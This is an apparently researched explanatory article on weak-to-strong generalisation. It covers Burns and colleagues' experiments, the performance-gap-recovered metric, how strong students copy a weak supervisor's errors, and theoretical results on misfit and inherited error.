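# Whether the weak-to-strong generalisation gap is intrinsic or can be closed by better training

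## The experiment and the gap it measures

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model that learns a task from a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model, but less accurate than it would have become with correct labels. It is an open question whether this shortfall comes from crude training methods or from the flawed labels themselves.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made the effect well known with an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They designed it as a small-scale version of a problem they expected later. Developers steer language models with human feedback, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may no longer be able to judge it. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced the human supervisor with a small language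 model and the superhuman model with a much larger one, and measured how much the larger model learned.

### How the experiment runs

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that adjusts the model on examples of one task. A hard label names a single class, such as "correct", while a soft label gives each class a probability, such as 70% correct and 30% incorrect. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a weighted average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each class, with the label's probabilities as the weights. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies. Developers train the reward model on human choices between pairs of replies, then train the chatbot to score well.

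Burns and colleagues based their language tasks on 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. All the models were pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The procedure for one dataset has four steps.

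1. The experimenters split the data in half, keeping related questions (those about the same passage, for instance) on the same side. They fine-tune the small model on the first half with the ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicts the answers in the second half. Its class probabilities become the weak labels. It has never trained on these questions, so it cannot simply repeat correct answers it has memorised.
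3. The experimenters fine-tune the large model, the strong student, on the second half with the weak labels. Naive fine-tuning means doing this with ordinary cross-entropy and no other change. Even the decision when to stop training relies on weak labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters mark with correct answers.

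A student that minimised its loss perfectly would reproduce its supervisor's labels, errors included, because cross-entropy against a weak label of 0.7 is lowest when the student also outputs 0.7. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the experiment with public models, points out that a student can therefore beat its supervisor only if it isn't too good at lowering its loss. Students do overfit to weak labels as training goes on. How closely they copy the supervisor affects both how much they improve on it and how far they fall short of the ceiling.

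### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each run in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%. The student has recovered 15 of the 25 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling.

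The ratio makes results comparable across tasks of different difficulty, but it is unreliable when the denominator is small. If the supervisor scores 83% and the ceiling is 85%, half a percentage point of student accuracy moves PGR by 0.25, compared with 0.02 in the earlier example. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 84% is about 1.2 points, more than half of the whole gap. Some of that noise cancels because all three models answer the same questions, but much of it remains. EleutherAI dropped four of the 25 datasets from its replication, which used a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion, because all three models scored above 0.999 on the group's accuracy measure and the ratio was uninformative. Experimenters can avoid the problem by picking models that are far apart in accuracy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*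 (2026) gives a substantial gap as one reason for its choice of model pair. Results from such pairs are less noisy, but they describe wide gaps better than narrow ones.

A higher PGR also doesn't always mean a better student. In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old vision network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise classifiers built on two newer networks. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The larger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

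PGR also doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports tests on photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Under 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the naive student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative.

### What naive fine-tuning recovered in 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the same comparison on three families of tasks. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model is given the moves leading to a position and must produce the best next move. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test. The weak label was a hard label, the supervisor's single most likely move. The third family used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models, and its weak label was the supervisor's probability that a human would prefer one reply to another.

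| Task family | PGR under naive fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Stays low |

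Surprisingly, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. In most settings they still fell well short of the ceiling, and the shortfall varied too much between task families for a single figure to describe it.

In the chess experiments, PGR fell partly because larger students were held to higher ceilings, as in image classification, and partly because the accuracy of students with the weakest supervisors hardly rose with student size. Some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR cannot show this loss because its zero point is the supervisor's accuracy, not the student's accuracy before fine-tuning, so a student can have a positive PGR and still have lost ability in training.

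Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their setting may be easier than supervising superhuman models. The large models' pre-training data probably included similar questions with human-level answers, so the relevant ability may have been easy to elicit. Also, nobody had trained the large models to predict a smaller model's answers, whereas a future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say. Both differences would make the gaps measured in 2023 smaller than those that matter for superhuman models.

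### What the ceiling stands for

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows" about the task, but they measure only the accuracy of one fine-tuning run on one set of correct labels. That accuracy can be higher or lower than the ceiling they describe.

The ceiling can be too low. When Burns and colleagues first gave their reward models extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, the models trained on correct labels improved too, so the earlier ceiling had left some ability unused. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a related result from 180 training runs on open models with the confidence loss (an added term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions). The student started at an average accuracy of 75.1%. The supervisor was 4.1 points higher than that,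 the trained student 7.4 points higher and the usual ceiling 11.2 points higher. A more generous ceiling, which also counts questions that only the supervisor got right, was 14.1 points higher. These averages give the same students a PGR of 0.46 against the usual ceiling and 0.33 against the generous one. The generous ceiling is probably too high, since pooling two models' right answers also pools their lucky guesses. But the trained students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, so the usual ceiling is not an upper bound on what a student can learn.

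The ceiling can also be too high as a measure of the student's prior knowledge. Correct labels bring out what a model learned in pre-training, but they can also teach it new things, such as a dataset's conventions for borderline cases. A better way of drawing out existing knowledge would not recover these, because the pre-trained student never knew them.

The measured gap also depends on which correct labels the ceiling model trains on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on a kind of data they did not train on. The naive student scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test domain, but only 1.15 points below one trained on correct labels from the student's own training domain. The 5.22-point difference came from the change of domain, not from weak supervision. On data from the training domain, the best method in the same comparison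 scored an average of 0.11 points above its ceiling.

### Three senses of "intrinsic"

The claim that the gap is intrinsic can mean three different things, depending on which changes the gap would have to persist through.

- The gap belongs to naive fine-tuning. The same student could reach the ceiling from the same weak labels if the loss, the treatment of the labels or the training procedure were better.
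- The gap belongs to a given student, learning rule and set of weak labels. Some of the supervisor's errors then pass into the student however many weak labels there are, until one of those three things changes.
- The gap binds every method that sees no correct labels. The available data do not settle what the right answers are, so no amount of ingenuity can recover them.

Only the last of these would make the gap permanent for a supervisor who cannot obtain the truth.

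To test whether naive fine-tuning is at fault, researchers keep the models and weak labels the same, change the training method, and check whether PGR rises on tasks not used to choose the method. Some trials have shown large rises. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised Burns and colleagues' median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In 2026, a search by AI agents at Anthropic raised PGR for one small pair of models to 0.97, from a best of 0.23 that two researchers had reached in a week of tuning. But EleutherAI found no consistent improvement over 21 datasets from changing the loss, relabelling the data or filtering it, and suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything its student "knows". That is a reasonable reading for those models, though an untried method could still work.

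If the gap depends on the student, the learning rule and the labels, the useful evidence is about which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits. One test is to keep adding weak labels and see whether the gap levels off above zero. Another is to use a student with different pre-training and see whether the gap changes. Theory can identify the inherited errors more exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear in their labels, with squared error as the loss. In their analysis, a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. They give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, so the supervisor's accuracy does not determine the size of the gap.

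A gap of this kind can come from the training method even when the data contain enough information to close it. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", each with its own way of answering. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept. The learner sees answers from the unaligned strong model and biased answers from an aligned weak one. Under these assumptions, training the strong model on the weak answers converges to the wrong result even with unlimited data, and so does training it on weak answers that it has first rewritten. A third procedure, based on deconvolution (a statistical technique for undoing a blur), converges to the right result from the same kinds of data. However, it assumes that the mathematical form of every concept is known, and Somerstep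 and colleagues call it idealised and possibly impractical.

The claim about every method without correct labels needs a different argument, based on two possible worlds that look identical to the learner but have different right answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are the same and only the truth differs. Learning from the first supervisor raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A student with correct labels would reach an error of 1 in either world, so the PGRs are −0.44 and 0.29. Because a learner without correct labels cannot tell which world it is in, any rule it uses to decide whether to train on the weak labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A limited number of correct labels is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

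That proof concerns the worst case, which pre-training may rule out because it gives a language model a great deal of knowledge about which answers are plausible. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models without any outside labels, weak or correct. Their algorithm searches for a set of answers that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other, then trains the model on them. It matched training on correct labels at judging truthful answers and at checking solutions to school mathematics problems. For tasks like these, the lack of correct labels evidently does not make a gap unavoidable.

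The same team then built a task to defeat the method. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and nothing in the instructions revealed this. Accuracy was no better than chance, which shows that pre-training alone can leave a task undetermined. Weak labels could still help in such a case, because labels from someone with even a partial preference for sun poems would have supplied some of the missing information. The method's successes also need a caveat, because *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the prompting and probing methods it studied all performed worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. It concludes that earlier tests on idealised datasets may have been too optimistic.

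## How the student comes to copy its supervisor's errors

Naive fine-tuning rewards a student equally for reproducing its weak supervisor's right and wrong labels. The student may therefore learn to predict the label its supervisor would give, errors included, instead of the correct answer. Researchers call this imitation, and it is one explanation for the gap. If imitation causes the gap, long training should eventually lower accuracy, and errors that are easy to predict should do more damage than errors that look random.

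### Why a perfect fit removes the gain

Burns and colleagues point out that a flexible enough student with unlimited weak labels would fit them perfectly and end at a PGR of 0. Any gain over the supervisor therefore depends on an imperfect fit, which can come from limited data, limited training time or the student's inability to represent some of the errors.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit, which is the measured disagreement between the two models. Training lowers the misfit, so it also lowers the largest possible gain over the supervisor. A large misfit doesn't guarantee a gain, because the bound also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

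Stopping training early is one way to keep the student from fitting the supervisor perfectly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse this in networks simple enough to describe with formulas. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, which is its only source of error, while the student is infinitely wide. The student learns the supervisor's function as a sum of components, each at its own speed. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with strength ψ. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of a component with strength 1 but only 5% of a component with strength 0.01. If the truth lies mostly in the strong components and the supervisor's errors mostly in the weak ones, a student stopped at t = 5 has learned most of the truth and few of the errors. By t = 500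 it has learned 99% of the weak component too, and with endless training its error equals the supervisor's.

In this model, early stopping can narrow the gap but not close it. On a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, the student's error is never below the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, whereas the same student could approach zero error with correct labels. The best stopping time also depends on the truth the student is supposed to learn, and simple and complicated parts of the same truth can need incompatible stopping times. The gain disappears if the supervisor is too small to represent the truth at all. These results rest on an approximation that matches the simulations closely.

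A perfect fit to a limited set of weak labels can be harmless, however. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial images that contain easy signals, hard signals and irrelevant noise. The supervisor can use only the easy signals and guesses when an image has none, while the student can use both kinds. When data are scarce, the student can fit a wrong label by memorising the noise in that image. It still learns the real signals and classifies new images almost perfectly if it has enough images, but does badly if it has too few. When data are abundant, the student first learns to classify correctly despite the wrong labels, and its test error falls near zero. In experiments, training it until it fitted every label brought the test error back close to the supervisor's. This happens because the student learns the supervisor's errors as a pattern that carries over to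 new images, unlike the memorised noise in a single image.

### Accuracy over the course of training

On the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues found that a student could overfit before it had seen any example twice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training examples). Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised examples it has seen many times, but repetition cannot explain this fall. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

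"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) measured the damage from copying the supervisor's errors by using correct labels to find the best point to stop training. Stopping there raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. On the language tasks, stopping according to the weak labels gained only about 5 points, a third of the available improvement. Nobody could use the best stopping point in practice, because finding it requires the correct answers. The figures are also slightly too high, because the best point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

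Even so, the improvement is small compared with the whole gap on reward modelling, where naive PGR was only about 10%. Most of that shortfall was already present when the student was performing at its best. Some of it may still come from imitation, because a student can copy errors while its overall accuracy is rising.

Longer training can make the student less accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to recognise the more harmless of two replies, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples. As they added epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. Repeating the examples could have contributed to this fall. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes another possible cause, using a theoretical model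 in which too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the student forget a difficult skill it had learned in pre-training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports overfitting to wrong weak labels in three families of language models on mathematics problems.

Accuracy can also level off instead of falling. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that starts close to the truth because of its pre-training. At a distance r from the truth, training pulls the student closer with a strength of at least μr² − φr, where μ describes how steeply the loss rises around the truth and φ describes how far the weak labels distort the direction of training. This bound is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ, so the student is guaranteed to improve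 only until it reaches that distance. More accurate labels shorten the distance, but adding more labels with the same bias does not.

### How many of the errors the student repeats

A direct way to look for imitation is to count how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so higher agreement means that the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under naive fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three task families.

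For yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic gives the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats:

share repeated = 1/2 + (agreement − student accuracy) / (2 × (1 − supervisor accuracy))

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 76%, and the two agree on 84% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, the student repeats 19 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, a share of 0.63, and corrects the other 11. It also makes 5 new mistakes on questions the supervisor got right. With the confidence loss, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a few settings, so those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisors' errors.

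A student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives a cleaner measure by considering only questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The weakly trained students answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they repeated 28.1% of the errors that better labels would have let them avoid. These students were trained with the confidence loss, and students trained without it probably repeat more.

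Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. If copying depended only on a model's capacity, larger students would have repeated more errors. They probably repeated fewer because pre-trained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had a similar difficulty when training one model to match another.

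This result suggests that imitation does not fully explain the gap. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on chess puzzles and reward modelling, yet PGR fell with student size on the chess puzzles and stayed low on reward modelling. More copying is therefore unlikely to explain the widening gap in chess. In a further preliminary test, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels. The students reproduced the supervisor's answers less well, particularly early in training, but did not become more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which are standard ways to discourage a close fit, brought no significant improvement either.

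### Errors that are easy to predict

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested whether this matters by creating weak labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error.

The simplest version of the experiment used a dataset of science questions and linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal features. Each supervisor used only some of the features, while the student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was correct.

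Burns and colleagues then started from the correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy was the same as before. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the original supervisor, having removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

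Random errors do little harm because they cancel out given enough data. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct answer is still the most common label among any large group of similar questions. A student that fits these labels as well as possible gives the correct answer a probability of 70%, and so chooses it. The argument that unlimited data leads to a PGR of 0 therefore applies only to errors that depend on the question.

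The same pattern appeared when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models. They flipped correct labels according to several rules, always matching the accuracy of a real weak supervisor, and PGR varied widely from rule to rule.

| Which labels are wrong | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Those a real weak supervisor gets wrong | Often a period of improvement, then overfitting to the errors |
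| Those on the longest prompts | Overfitting set in much faster |
| A random selection | Accuracy often improved throughout |

If a supervisor consistently mislabels long prompts, the student can easily learn to do the same, but it cannot learn a rule for random label flips because none exists. A real supervisor's errors lie between these extremes. Burns and colleagues warn that good results with random errors are weak evidence about human supervision, since people's mistakes are not random.

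The most extreme test added a sentence to every question that stated the weak label and asked for the student's opinion. The student could then match its labels perfectly by copying one word. Average PGR was 0.002 with naive fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The figure of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so the average is indistinguishable from zero, although the confidence loss did help on several tasks. The added sentence took away none of the students' knowledge, but it made copying the easiest way to fit the labels.

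### Spurious correlations

Outside artificial tests, easily learned errors often come from spurious correlations, where a feature usually accompanies a label without determining it. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier may learn to rely on the water. It then makes predictable mistakes on photographs of waterbirds on land.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask whether a student can still improve on a supervisor that has learned from such data. The supervisor trains on correctly labelled data with some share of minority examples, then labels new data for the student, in which that share may be different. For a linear regression model, they prove that the student beats its supervisor whenever the two shares are equal and the student has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student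 can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

One case of their theorem is short enough to work through. Suppose that half of the test examples belong to the minority, and that the student distinguishes the groups by features unrelated to those the supervisor uses. With unlimited weak labels, the two errors are proportional to:

- supervisor: p + (0.5 − a)² × m
- student: 1 + (b − a)² × m

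Here a is the minority share in the supervisor's data and b is the minority share in the student's data. The number p is at least 2 and grows with the number of group features that the supervisor uses, while m measures how different the groups are. If p = 2, m = 20 and a = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1 if b is also 0.4, but 2.8 if b is 0.1. When b is 0.1, the student learns from the supervisor's answers on a mix of examples for which the supervisor is less reliable.

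Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four image datasets, using pre-trained vision models and training only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from data with few or no minority examples, the student gained most if its own data were similarly unbalanced, and gained less as they became more balanced. This is surprising because balanced data normally protect a model from spurious correlations. More balance in the student's data did help when the supervisor had been trained on balanced data.

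They also tested a remedy that doesn't require identifying the minority examples. After the usual weak-to-strong training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that gives less weight to labels to which it assigns low probability. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average improvement over naive fine-tuning ranged from 4.32% to 11.73% across the four datasets. These are relative increases in accuracy, so they do not show how much of the gap the method closed.

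When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. Removing the selection lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 0.5 to 1 point. The selection tended to remove minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix. At least part of the generalisation gap in this setting therefore came from a data mismatch that better training could reduce with the same weak labels.

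### Similar models gain less

The regression theory also predicts that a student gains more when it represents the groups differently from its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a related pattern in language models. Its measure of similarity corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

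Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer instead of only their final choices.

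The experiment paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 language tasks. It measured how similar each student's mistakes were to its supervisor's before training, and compared this with how much training raised the student's accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students gained much less from supervisors that already made similar mistakes.

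Much of this correlation probably reflects differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind a fine-tuned supervisor tends to answer differently from it, and also has more to gain. After adjusting for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The experiment also cannot show that similarity causes the smaller gains, because there was no way to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

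Shared weaknesses are a plausible cause of the copying. A student that tends to make the same mistakes as its supervisor is unlikely to depart from a wrong label, and training on that label can strengthen a mistake it would have made anyway. A student with different weaknesses can avoid copying some wrong labels and still learn from some right ones.

### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may predict human mistakes much better than these students predicted those of smaller models. A model with that ability will repeat the mistakes only if fine-tuning favours predicting what the labeller would say over predicting what is true. Weak labels do favour imitation, because the labeller's judgements fit them better than the truth does. If the labeller is right 80% of the time, a student that knows the truth but cannot tell where the labeller will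 go wrong has an average cross-entropy of about 0.5 per label, compared with zero for a student that predicts the labeller perfectly. Each additional label adds to the advantage of imitation. Pre-training might make the truth so much easier to elicit that brief fine-tuning finds it first, but longer training would push the student towards imitation.

The test with the weak label in the prompt shows what happens when imitation is trivially easy. Human labels are probably harder to predict. People make careless mistakes, and different people make different ones, so some of their errors should cancel out, as random label flips do. The remaining errors would be those that many people share, such as a preference for confident but wrong explanations. A model trained on human text has probably seen many examples of these errors, and collecting more human labels would not correct them.

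*Great Models Think Alike* compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If this trend continues, models may gain less from supervision by other models. However, the paper compared models of roughly equal ability, so its finding doesn't directly predict how a strong model will respond to supervision by a much weaker model or a person.

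The finding that larger students copy less is weak evidence about human supervision, because it was measured on errors that the students had little opportunity to learn in pre-training. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check, in which people with about a third-grader's knowledge would label the data for the strongest available models. This would show whether larger students still copy less when the errors are human.

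## Which errors a student must inherit

A student cannot copy an error that it cannot represent. Suppose a student model learns to score essays from a supervisor's labels, and its predictions depend only on an essay's vocabulary and length. It cannot learn the supervisor's bias toward essays submitted on Mondays, but it can learn a bias toward long essays, and more weak labels will only make it copy that bias more exactly. Part of the gap can therefore remain however much data the student has. For some simple models, the size of that part follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

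### The geometry of squared error

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) analyses a student that keeps its pre-trained features fixed and learns only how to combine them into a number, such as a score. Training minimises the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. The difference that remains is called the misfit.

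Imagine every possible scoring rule as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The rules that the student can express form a flat plane. Suppose that the true rule lies in this plane and the supervisor's rule lies somewhere above it. Training takes the student to the point of the plane closest to the supervisor, which is directly below it. The supervisor, the student and the truth are then the corners of a triangle with a right angle at the student, so:

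supervisor's error = misfit + student's error

The misfit is the supervisor's squared distance from the plane. The student removes this part of the supervisor's error and inherits the part that lies along the plane.

The algebra takes a few lines. Write f for the truth, w for the weak label, s for the student's prediction and E for the average over inputs. Because w − f = (w − s) + (s − f),

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − f)]

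The last term is zero. The student and the truth both lie in the plane, so the student could move in either direction along the line through them. If the last term were not zero, a small move in one of those directions would bring the student closer to the weak labels, but the trained student is already the closest point in the plane. This leaves the equation above.

A similar result holds when the student's possible rules form any convex set, not only a plane. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The rules that give only scores between 0 and 1 are one example. The student can still move towards the truth without leaving the set, but it may be at the edge and unable to move the opposite way. The last term can then be positive but not negative, so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

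For example, suppose the truth is 0.8, the weak label is 1.2 and the student cannot go above 1, so it predicts 1. The supervisor's squared error is 0.16 and the misfit is 0.04, so the theorem guarantees a student error of at most 0.12, and the actual error is 0.04.

The bound by Yao, Yang and colleagues in the previous section allowed a student with a large misfit to be better or worse than its supervisor. Here such a student can only be better, because it can represent the true function.

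### Why more labels don't help

Suppose the essay supervisor has an average squared error of 5. Overrating long essays accounts for 3 and overrating Monday's essays for 2, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The student can express the length error but not the Monday error, so its misfit is 2 and its error is 3. If it were trained on correct scores, its error would be 0. PGR calculated from these errors is (5 − 3) / (5 − 0) = 0.4.

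No number of extra labels from this supervisor will raise that figure or reduce the inherited error of 3. More labels only help the student locate the closest point in its plane more exactly. In Charikar and colleagues' bound for limited data, the allowance for sampling error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

A student with different features could do better or worse. If the true scores didn't depend on length or the day of the week, a student whose features captured neither would filter out both errors and reach a PGR of 1. A student whose features captured both would reproduce the supervisor and have a PGR of 0. As long as the student can already express the truth, adding features can only increase the error it inherits. This agrees with OpenAI's experiment on science questions, in which a linear student with all of its supervisor's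 features hardly improved on the supervisor.

A second supervisor would also improve the result if it were equally accurate and the errors the student could inherit from it were unrelated to those of the first. Averaging the two sets of labels would then halve the inherited error to 1.5 and raise PGR, still measured from a single supervisor, to 0.7. If both supervisors overrated long essays by the same amount, averaging would not reduce that error. A small number of correctly scored essays would then be more useful, because the student would need to learn only one number, the correction for length.

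### When the student cannot express the truth

The triangle argument fails if the truth lies outside the student's plane. Part of the truth is then beyond the student even when it trains on correct labels, and this part sets the error of the ceiling model. A student trained on weak labels misses the same part and also inherits the supervisor's error within the plane:

student's error = ceiling's error + inherited error

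The gap between the student and its ceiling therefore equals the inherited error, whether or not the student can express the truth. Suppose the supervisor's error is again 5, of which the student inherits 3, but the ceiling's error is now also 3. The student's error is then 3 + 3 = 6, worse than its supervisor's, and PGR is −0.5.

In this situation a large misfit may be a bad sign, because it can include things the supervisor got right and the student failed to learn. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping their models, so that the better one supervised the worse one. The misfit then matched the accuracy that the student lost relative to its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when both models had little pre-training data, because the smaller network, with two layers, had learned better features than the larger one, with eight. The model with more capacity is therefore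 not always the "strong" one.

They also tested the theory on predicting molecular properties. The student was a pre-trained chemistry model and the supervisors were eight much smaller models. Across three datasets, the student's gain broadly followed its misfit. Subtracting the misfit from a supervisor's error should give an upper limit on the student's error, and they used this difference to choose a supervisor.

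| Dataset | Lowest calculated limit | Actual error of that student | Lowest actual error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop (solubility in fat) | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving) | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on two of the three datasets, but the limits were wrong every time, and two were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Limited data and truths the student cannot fully express evidently matter in practice. The calculation also uses the supervisor's true error, so it requires some correct labels.

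### Cross-entropy

Language model training usually minimises cross-entropy, for which squared distance is not the natural measure. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the student. Bregman divergences satisfy their own version of the Pythagorean inequality, so the student's error is again at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

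The extension has two conditions. First, training must minimise the KL divergence with its two distributions in the reverse of the usual order, which changes its value. Second, the student's possible rules must form a convex set. Those of an ordinary classifier do not, because the average of two logistic curves is not usually a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the outputs of k classifiers, which restores the guarantee up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

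In tests with GPT-2 models on four language datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, as expected, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss, so they could not fully learn those labels. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured errors against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct labels, the gain matched the misfit much more closely.

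### Feature overlap

The essay supervisor's errors were fixed habits. A supervisor can also make errors because it learned from a few noisy labels, and different labels would have led to different errors. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study this case for a supervisor and student that can both express the truth almost perfectly. In their example, a model can recognise the make of a car from its logo or its body design. If the supervisor relies on design and the student on logos, the supervisor's mistakes about design act as random noise in the student's training and cancel out over many examples.

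Suppose the supervisor uses d_w independent features and the student uses d_s. The overlap d_o measures how far the two sets of features coincide, from zero up to the size of the smaller set. If the student trains on N weak labels, the errors due to noise are:

- supervisor: c × d_w
- student: c × [d_o + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_o)]

The factor c is the same in both lines and falls as the supervisor gets more correct labels. The student's second term disappears as N grows, but the first remains, and noise in the shared features passes to the student in full.

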